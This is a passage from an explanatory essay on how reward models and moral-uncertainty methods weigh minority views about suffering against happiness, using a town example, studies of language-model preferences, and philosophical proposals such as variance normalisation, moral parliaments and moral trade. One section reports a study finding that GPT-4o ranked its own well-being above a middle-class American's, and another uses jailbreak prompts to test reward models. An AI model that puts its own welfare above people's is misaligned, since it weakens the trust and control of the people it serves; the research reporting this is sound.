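The two methods agree if raters' scores scatter around the average in the same way for every option. But when raters disagree about how much suffering matters, their scores differ more on plans that contain more suffering. At c = 1, the ten and the ninety differ by 12 points on P, by 3 on Q and not at all on R.

No algorithm could fix this using comparisons alone. If nobody wavers, the residents give exactly the same answers at c = 0.05 and at c = 1, but P has the higher average score in the first case and Q in the second. Any method that uses only those answers must return the same ranking both times, so it is wrong at least once. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They don't conclude that the average is always better, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An average of scores could let Eva, with her absolute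 view of suffering, overrule everyone, whereas a pooled reward model would give her one capped vote.

### Learning a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, a proposed method, gives each answer a range of possible scores with a probability for each. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree. Engineers can then rank answers by a score near the bottom of the range instead of the average, which penalises answers that some raters strongly dislike.

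They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Half of the comparisons came from raters asked to choose the more helpful answer and half from raters asked to choose the less harmful one, and the reward model's training data did not label which was which. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model failed on a prompt if it scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

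| Training data and method | Jailbreaks on which it failed | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, ranked near the bottom | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious ranking cut the failures almost in half. Learning a range of scores was not enough, since ranking by the average of the range failed on 32.1 percent of the jailbreaks. The first three rows also show that the mix of instructions acts as a weight on avoiding harm. The engineers choose that mix, so a reward model can give avoiding harm much more or much less weight than its raters do.

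Applied to the town, the method could protect the ten. The cautious ranking used the score 1 percent from the bottom of the range, so a group of 2 percent could affect it but a group of half a percent might not. It would behave somewhat like maximin with a minimum group size. But the method treats the scores of any two options as independent. It could show that some residents hate P, but not that the same people object to every noisy plan, or that their reason is suffering.

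### Separate models, the worst-off group and a choice of viewpoints

Engineers can also train a separate reward model for each group, which prevents the majority's comparisons from outweighing the ten's. They then have to combine the models or choose between them. One option is maximin, applied to groups instead of individuals.

This raises a problem that maximin on the original scores did not have, because comparisons reveal only the differences between a group's scores and leave the zero point arbitrary. The penalty on large scores sets each model's average score to zero, so the ninety's scores for P, Q and R become 1.2, 0.7 and −1.8, and at c = 1 the ten's become −5.8, 2.7 and 3.2. The lowest scores for the three are then −5.8, 0.7 and −1.8, so Q wins, whereas R won under maximin on the original scores. Q also wins at c = 0.05. A group's size still makes no difference once it has its own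 model, so the result depends on who counts as a group.

A steerable system postpones the choice until someone uses it, then answers from whichever viewpoint the user requests. This suits private questions. Anna could ask what a strict negative utilitarian would do with a bequest, though for advice about her sister's birthday she would probably want a system that reflected all her values. Steering doesn't help the town, because everyone near the hospital gets the same festival. Ali, Zhao and colleagues write in a 2026 conference paper, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, that proposals for steerable models and similar approaches remain largely theoretical.

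### Training on different people's ratings

Ali and colleagues tested group-specific training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. This produced 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases. The researchers then trained seven fairly small language models on different selections of the ratings. They mostly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot to fit comparisons without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time.

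The models' scores differed slightly but consistently depending on whose ratings they were trained on. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The researchers describe these differences as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points.

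The form of the ratings and how disagreement was handled mattered more. The table shows how much each choice lowered toxicity compared with an untrained model.

| Choice | Version | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | 0.242 |
| | Three points | 0.225 |
| | Two points | 0.198 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| | Majority vote | 0.158 |
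| | Keep one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| | Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. It also gave the researchers about three times as many ratings to train on, which could explain part of the advantage. But averaging worked almost as well, and it leaves only one rating per answer, as majority voting does. So majority voting probably discards useful information about how strongly people objected. The poor result for unanimous ratings is harder to interpret, because only about 15 percent of the answers had them.

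The two-point scale has the same weakness as a pooled comparison, since it records which side a rater is on and little else. A five-point scale also records some intensity, but only up to a cap. A rater whose objection is slightly stronger than "strongly disagree" and a rater who finds the answer unbearable both tick the last box.

Training for two qualities at once also weakened the effect on toxicity. Models trained on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, while those also trained on emotional awareness ratings reduced it by 0.159. With another training method, group relative policy optimisation, the reduction was only 0.020. How much a set of ratings influences a model therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as on who gave the ratings.

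We can infer little from these results about whether a rare moral view would survive the training. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and emotional awareness, and a model can become less toxic without representing anyone's minority opinion. Their groups were also demographic, and agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Negative utilitarians would be scattered across these groups, since Caviola and colleagues found that gender and politics explain little about people's exchange ratios. A model for women or for liberals could therefore obscure their view as much as a model for everyone.

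A simulated citizens' assembly has a similar weakness. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) retrained a language model to match the preferences of such an assembly and found that this reduced the model's political bias. They based the simulated citizens on profiles from United States census data, which cover facts such as age and income but not how people weigh suffering.

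Raters can also choose only among the answers they see. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the preferences of 21 language models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. If no answer in the data puts reducing suffering first, no method of counting the ratings can recover that view.

### How language models weigh suffering against happiness

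So much of language models' training concerns harm that one might expect them to lean towards reducing suffering. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) say in *Positive Alignment* that preventing harm dominates existing alignment research, and compare this with negative utilitarian intuitions, since in both cases it is easier to agree on what is bad than on what is good. The comparison is loose because a chatbot that refuses to help build a weapon is following a rule about its own actions, while negative utilitarianism would also require it to relieve suffering that it did nothing to cause.

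Mazeika and colleagues studied how 23 language models weigh 500 outcomes by describing two outcomes at a time and asking the model which it would prefer. They then fitted a score to each outcome to explain the model's choices. The largest models were very consistent, with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted scores predicted 94.4 percent of the choices that were not used to fit them.

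Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by varying the quantities. The rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, equated about ten lives in the United States with one in Japan and put the model's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same method could produce an exchange rate between suffering and happiness, but the rates they report compare lives in different countries and the well-being of different people and AI systems.

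Critics object to the forced choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared lives in different countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint and consistently valued them equally. When the researchers removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries appeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, they did so between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. This would be a serious problem for measuring an exchange ratio, because a model that was indifferent between removing a unit of suffering and adding a unit of happiness would have to pick one. If some quirk of wording tipped it towards removing suffering every time, it would look like a negative utilitarian.

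Averaging can also create a value system. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas that varied in severity and option order. After averaging the twelve versions of each comparison, the researchers found a stable ranking of moral principles, similar to most people's. For Google's Gemini, that stability disappeared when they looked at the individual sets of dilemmas.

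Some developers ask a language model to estimate a person's preferences, which might be an easy way to supply the intensities that comparisons leave out. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. They found that no single set of values could faithfully summarise the models' answers. A model's estimate of what Anna would give up to relieve a stranger's pain could therefore depend on how the developer asks.

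Several experiments test how models weigh their own pain and pleasure, rather than other people's. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, designed a game in which a model tries to score points and is told that some moves will cause it pain or pleasure. According to *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), most of the models avoided pain more than they sought pleasure. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) repeats the game with Gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google model. The model almost never chose the highest-scoring move when that move came with pain, however mild. When a lower-scoring move came with pleasure, the model chose it 98 percent of the time if the intensity was given as a number, but less than 1 percent of the time if it was described in words.

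A model that avoids pain in a game isn't thereby a negative utilitarian, any more than a person who would do anything to avoid a headache is. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds a zero point that separates experiences models treat as good from those they treat as bad. This too concerns what is good or bad for the model, so it doesn't establish how the model would weigh one stranger's agony against another's joy.

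There appears to be no published, checkable test of how language models trade other people's suffering against other people's happiness. An anonymous web essay, *Do LLMs prefer negative utilitarianism?*, claims to have run one, but it names none of the models and shows none of the prompts, so its figures can't be used as evidence. A proper test would have to vary the amounts of happiness and suffering to distinguish a mild priority for reducing suffering from an absolute one. It would also need a neutral answer option and a statement that the happiness and suffering are equally strong, like the one Caviola and colleagues gave their participants.

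## Whether a weakly held moral view should count for less

Even a perfect measure of how much each person cares about suffering would not settle how to use it. A town that adds up scores multiplies the score from Anna's strict negative utilitarianism by her weight of 0.05, while a town that counts votes ignores the weight. Engineers can build either procedure, so they need a moral reason to prefer one.

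### What Anna loses

The main reason to discount a weakly held view is that a person who cares little about a question loses little when others overrule her. If the council spends its fund on the street festival instead of painkillers, Anna loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on her own scale. If it closes the hall on the night of her sister's party, she loses 4.8. If the council could grant only one of these wishes, she would choose to keep the hall open. A procedure that gave both wishes equal weight would serve her badly by her own standards.

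The economist John Harsanyi gave this idea a mathematical basis in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences, and society's, obey the usual rules for choosing between gambles, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. He proved that society's score for an option must then be a weighted sum of people's scores, so a small gap in one person's scores makes only a small difference to the total. The proof does not determine the weights, but Harsanyi argued for equal ones by asking which society someone would choose if she had the same chance of becoming any of its members.

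Giving people equal weight requires a common unit for comparing their preferences. According to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, people's preferences alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea matters twice as much to Alice as the difference between beer and vodka matters to Bob. Anna's 0.05 likewise measures only how much she cares about suffering relative to her own family and work, so she may still care more about suffering than a neighbour who gives it a weight of 0.3 but feels little about anything.

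Adding up scores also gives strong feelings more weight, whatever they are about. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence disgusts a prejudiced majority, so that a utilitarian sum might favour removing them. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses R. M. Hare's reply that no actual Nazis had desires intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that numbers can make up for intensity. If persecution lowers each victim's score by 1,000 and raises each bigot's by 1, the total favours persecution once there are 1,001 bigots per victim.

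Amartya Sen's example, which Chang also discusses, compares two societies with identical utilities. In one, the government taxes a rich man to help a poor one, and in the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich one for pleasure. A sum of utilities cannot distinguish them. Anna's wish that strangers suffer less is not malicious, but how much a preference counts can't depend only on its strength if the reasons behind it matter.

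### A claim, not a want

Anna's view that no happiness makes up for anyone's suffering is a moral claim, not a request for something for herself. How strongly someone feels about a moral claim is little evidence of whether it is true. Similarly, if a retired engineer mentions that a bridge is unsafe, the town should check the bridge even if he doesn't feel strongly about it.

If moral views are treated as testimony, a view doesn't count for less because its holders care little about it, but it still counts for less if few people hold it. Suppose each of a hundred residents has a 51 percent chance of being right about the strict view, and they judge independently. If ninety reject the view and ten accept it, someone who began with even odds should end with odds of (0.51/0.49)⁸⁰, or about 25 to 1, against it, however strongly each resident feels. However, people pick up moral views from parents,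 teachers and friends, so ninety similar answers may reflect only a few independent judgements. The calculation also assumes that there is a moral truth. Someone who thinks moral views merely express attitudes will find Harsanyi's sum more natural.

At least when a model uses people's views as evidence, it is right to discount a view that someone gives a low weight out of doubt. Anna has no doubts about her view, so the model would be wrong to discount it as much as a doubter's.

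### Leaving moral views out of the count

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have given Anna's view no weight. As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person does or gets, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that treating people as equals means respecting their personal preferences and ignoring their external ones, because otherwise some people count more than once. Suppose a hospital patient wants a quiet night and three neighbours want him to have one. If the town counts all four preferences, his sleep counts four times, while the sleep of a patient with no sympathetic neighbours counts once.

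Anna's wish that the council buy painkillers for strangers is external, so on this view its intensity doesn't matter. The same goes for her neighbours' belief that happiness and suffering count equally.

One reply is that nobody gets a second vote, because each neighbour's preference counts only once, and ignoring it means ignoring something the neighbour cares about. A father's wish that his daughter recover is also external, and it may be his strongest preference. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman (1978), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Taking Rights Seriously*, concluded that Dworkin's arguments against utilitarianism are ultimately unconvincing. Chang proposes excluding only objectionable preferences, such as racist or malicious ones, so Anna's would presumably still count.

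Residents disagree about how to weigh suffering against happiness, and excluding their moral views doesn't avoid that question either. Suppose the town ignores everyone's ethics and looks only at how each festival plan affects people's own lives. An official who adds up the happiness and suffering with an exchange ratio of 1 will choose the all-night festival, and one who uses a ratio of 4 will choose the distant field. Someone still has to pick the ratio, but the residents no longer have a say.

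### Those whom nobody asks

Dworkin's argument about double counting assumes that the person who suffers is already counted. But hens, newborn babies and people born next century don't answer surveys or choose between train routes. If a resident wants hens to suffer less, counting her wish means that their suffering is counted once instead of not at all.

Suppose a new kind of cage would make eggs cheaper, so that each of a hundred residents gains 1 unit, while 500 hens lose 1 unit each. Counting both residents and hens, the total is 100 − 500 = −400, but a survey of the residents would measure only their gain of 100. Now suppose ten residents object on the hens' behalf. If each objection counts for 25 units, the total falls to −150 and the council rejects the cages. If the ten care less and each objection counts for 5 units, the total is 50 and the council approves the cages, even though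 the hens would suffer just as much.

This is a strong reason not to discount a view merely because its holders care little. Their lack of feeling is a fact about them, and others are harmed by it. But this doesn't support negative utilitarianism in particular, because surveys also leave out people who would have happy lives in a larger future, and a classical utilitarian can speak for them. The council could instead estimate the welfare of hens and babies and add it directly, but it would then need an exchange ratio for them and better evidence than the experts' conflicting ratings of chickens' lives.

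### A city with two decisions

Philosophers' methods for acting under moral uncertainty weight each theory by how probable a person thinks it is. A city can instead weight each view by the share of residents who hold it.

Suppose 2 percent of a city's residents are negative utilitarians. The city can build a stadium or leave the site empty, and it can turn an old warehouse into an ice rink or a pain clinic. The majority cares mostly about the stadium, and the minority mostly about the clinic.

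| Plan | Score of the 98 percent | Score of the 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Stadium and rink | 11 | 0 |
| Stadium and clinic | 10 | 10 |
| Rink only | 1 | 1 |
| Clinic only | 0 | 11 |

As before, we can multiply the minority's scores by c, the strength of its members' concern relative to the majority's.

### Expected value and the danger of fanaticism

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend weighting each theory's score by credence and adding the results, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. For every hundred residents, the stadium and rink score 98 × 11 = 1,078, the stadium and clinic score 980 + 20c, and the clinic alone scores 22c. The minority gets nothing at c = 0.05 or c = 1. It gets the clinic once c exceeds 4.9. If c exceeds 490, it also stops the stadium, so at c = 1,000 two people in a hundred determine the whole outcome.

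Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate this kind of fanaticism with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer. She still devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are about 10¹⁹ insects, more than a billion for every human. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not certain that she is making a mistake. Ignoring a small chance of an enormous wrong can also seem reckless.

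The method fails for Eva, who thinks no happiness can make up for any suffering, because expected value requires a finite score for every option. Suppose a gamble offers a lifetime of joy with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a headache. With finite scores, the gamble would be worth taking if the chance of a headache were small enough, but Eva would refuse it at any probability above zero. Scoring the headache at minus infinity represents her refusal, but then her view can decide every question that involves suffering, however small the share of the population that holds it. If another resident holds an equally absolute opposing view, the sum is undefined.

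### Giving each view the same spread

Variance normalisation still uses expected value but first puts the views on a common scale. For each view, the city calculates the variance of the scores across the plans, which is their average squared distance from the mean. It then divides the view's scores by the square root of the variance, so every view's scores have the same spread.

In the city, the two columns contain the same four numbers in a different order, so their spreads are equal at c = 1. Any other value of c has no effect once the city rescales the scores. The stadium and rink therefore win however large or small the minority's stakes are. Negative utilitarians would need to be more than one eleventh of the city (9.1 percent) to get the clinic. To stop the stadium as well, they would need more than 90.9 percent, because the stadium matters much less to them than the clinic.

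When moral views are scaled by the spread of their scores, a terrible option that nobody would choose can reduce a view's influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a charity administrator with four applications: cash for poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, the eradication of a disease, and migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals. A utilitarian who counts all animals scores them at 10, 20, 15 and −50. Including the rat experiments raises the standard deviation of her scores from 4.1 to 28.4, which cuts her influence on the choice among the other three to about a seventh. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options that no other option beats on every view.

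If the city approximates Eva's view with a very high exchange ratio, suffering accounts for almost all of her spread. After rescaling, her scores are nearly those of a strict negative utilitarian, so happiness no longer breaks ties. For someone with a lexical threshold view, a single plan that involves torture can account for nearly the whole spread, leaving her almost no influence over milder suffering. The essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds that no method of this general kind is immune to lying, unless it always lets the same view decide or sometimes picks an option that every view considers worse than another.

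### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom (2009) sketched another approach, in which theories send delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to their probability. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop it as follows:

1. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises.
2. They vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.
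3. The option with the most votes actually wins.

The hypothetical lottery gives even a large majority a reason to bargain. Without a deal, the city's delegates expect a 98 percent chance of the stadium and rink and a 2 percent chance of the clinic alone. The majority's expected score is 0.98 × 11 = 10.78, and the minority's is 0.02 × 11 = 0.22. If benefits are proportional to space, a deal that builds the stadium and gives a tenth of the warehouse to the clinic scores 10.9 for the majority and 1 for the minority, so both sides gain. Both gain from any deal that builds the stadium and gives the clinic between 2.2 and 22 percent of the warehouse. Multiplying the minority's scores by c does not change this range, since it multiplies the value of both the deal and the lottery.

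The minority gains by giving up its 2 percent chance of stopping the stadium. If the parliament considered the warehouse on its own, the minority would have nothing to offer and the clinic could get no more than 2 percent of the space. Larger packages of decisions leave more room for compromise, but Newberry and Ord admit that these packages quickly become too complicated to work out. Separate votes can also produce a cycle, in which two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

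Eva's delegates can take part because they only have to say which of two lotteries they prefer. But they would be easy to exploit, because they would trade every vote on questions that affect only happiness for a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of a headache.

### Bargaining from a fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the negotiations with a weighted version of the Nash product. For two views with weights p₁ and p₂, the solution maximises

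(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the views' scores for an option, and d₁ and d₂ are their scores for the fallback if they fail to agree. When the views are moral theories, it isn't clear what the fallback should be.

If each side's fallback is a score of zero, its worst in the table, the city builds the stadium and gives the clinic 22 percent of the warehouse. If the fallback is the lottery, the clinic gets about 2.6 percent. If the fallback is the stadium and rink, which the majority would choose anyway, the clinic gets nothing. The minority's c cancels out in all three cases, but its members' intensity still affects the result if the city uses it to set p₂. Counting each member as a twentieth of a person lowers the clinic's share from 22 percent to about 1 percent. This reduction is defensible if they doubt their view, but harder to justify if they are like Anna.

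Even a tiny group can get its way when failing to agree would be far worse for the majority than for the group. Suppose the state will take back a large grant if the city can't decide about the warehouse. For the majority, losing the grant would be 1,000 points worse than getting the clinic, while the negative utilitarians consider it no worse than getting the rink. The formula then gives the negative utilitarians the whole warehouse. If failing to agree meant the painless end of humanity, a strict negative utilitarian would prefer that to any future with suffering in it, so no agreement could leave both sides better off.

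The formula also treats giving the clinic 22 percent of the warehouse as equivalent to a 22 percent chance of giving it the whole warehouse. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to flip a weighted coin. In 2019 they tentatively preferred a form of expected value, but in the paper's 2024 version, published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, they call the choice an open question. They assume that every theory obeys the axioms of expected utility and don't know how to do without this assumption, so their formula can't accommodate Eva.

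A simpler approach gives each theory its own resources. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, divides a person's resources among theories in proportion to her credence in them and then models bargaining between them. In one proposal from the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a woman torn between two causes could give 60 percent of her earnings to global health charities and the rest to the other cause. Eva could spend her share of a budget without scoring anything. But this doesn't help with decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to settle other planets.

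### Trading across moral views

People can also trade with each other directly. In an example from *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015), Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor. He doesn't think animals matter morally, but going without meat is a small sacrifice for him, and both think the deal makes the world better.

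Even opponents can trade. Suppose a negative utilitarian and her colleague each plan to give $1,000 to a campaign, hers against settling other planets and his for it. If the donations would cancel out, they could both give the money to a hospital instead. Ord shows that such a deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each would then expect the two donations together to do only as much good as $500 given to their own campaign, so each should agree if a dollar for the hospital does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign. A negative utilitarian who expects settlement to multiply the world's suffering a thousandfold would probably refuse.

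If the city chooses the clinic over the rink, the 98 residents each lose 1 point and the other two each gain 10c. If money is worth the same to everyone, the two can compensate the rest when 20c exceeds 98, so again c must be above 4.9. At c = 0.05, they would offer the equivalent of 1 point in total. At c = 1,000, they would offer 20,000, but they can't pay more than they own. Trade therefore gives weakly held views less weight, but the people who hold those views decide how much less.

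Eva can trade too, since she only has to know which outcomes she prefers. No amount of happiness would persuade her to accept more suffering, but reducing suffering elsewhere might. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* suggests using surveys of exchange ratios to find compromises and trades of this kind.

The main practical obstacle is that Victoria has to trust that Paul is keeping his promise and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Ord also worries that people might start doing things others object to in the hope of getting paid to stop. Hens have nothing to offer Paul, so they depend on Victoria's willingness to pay.
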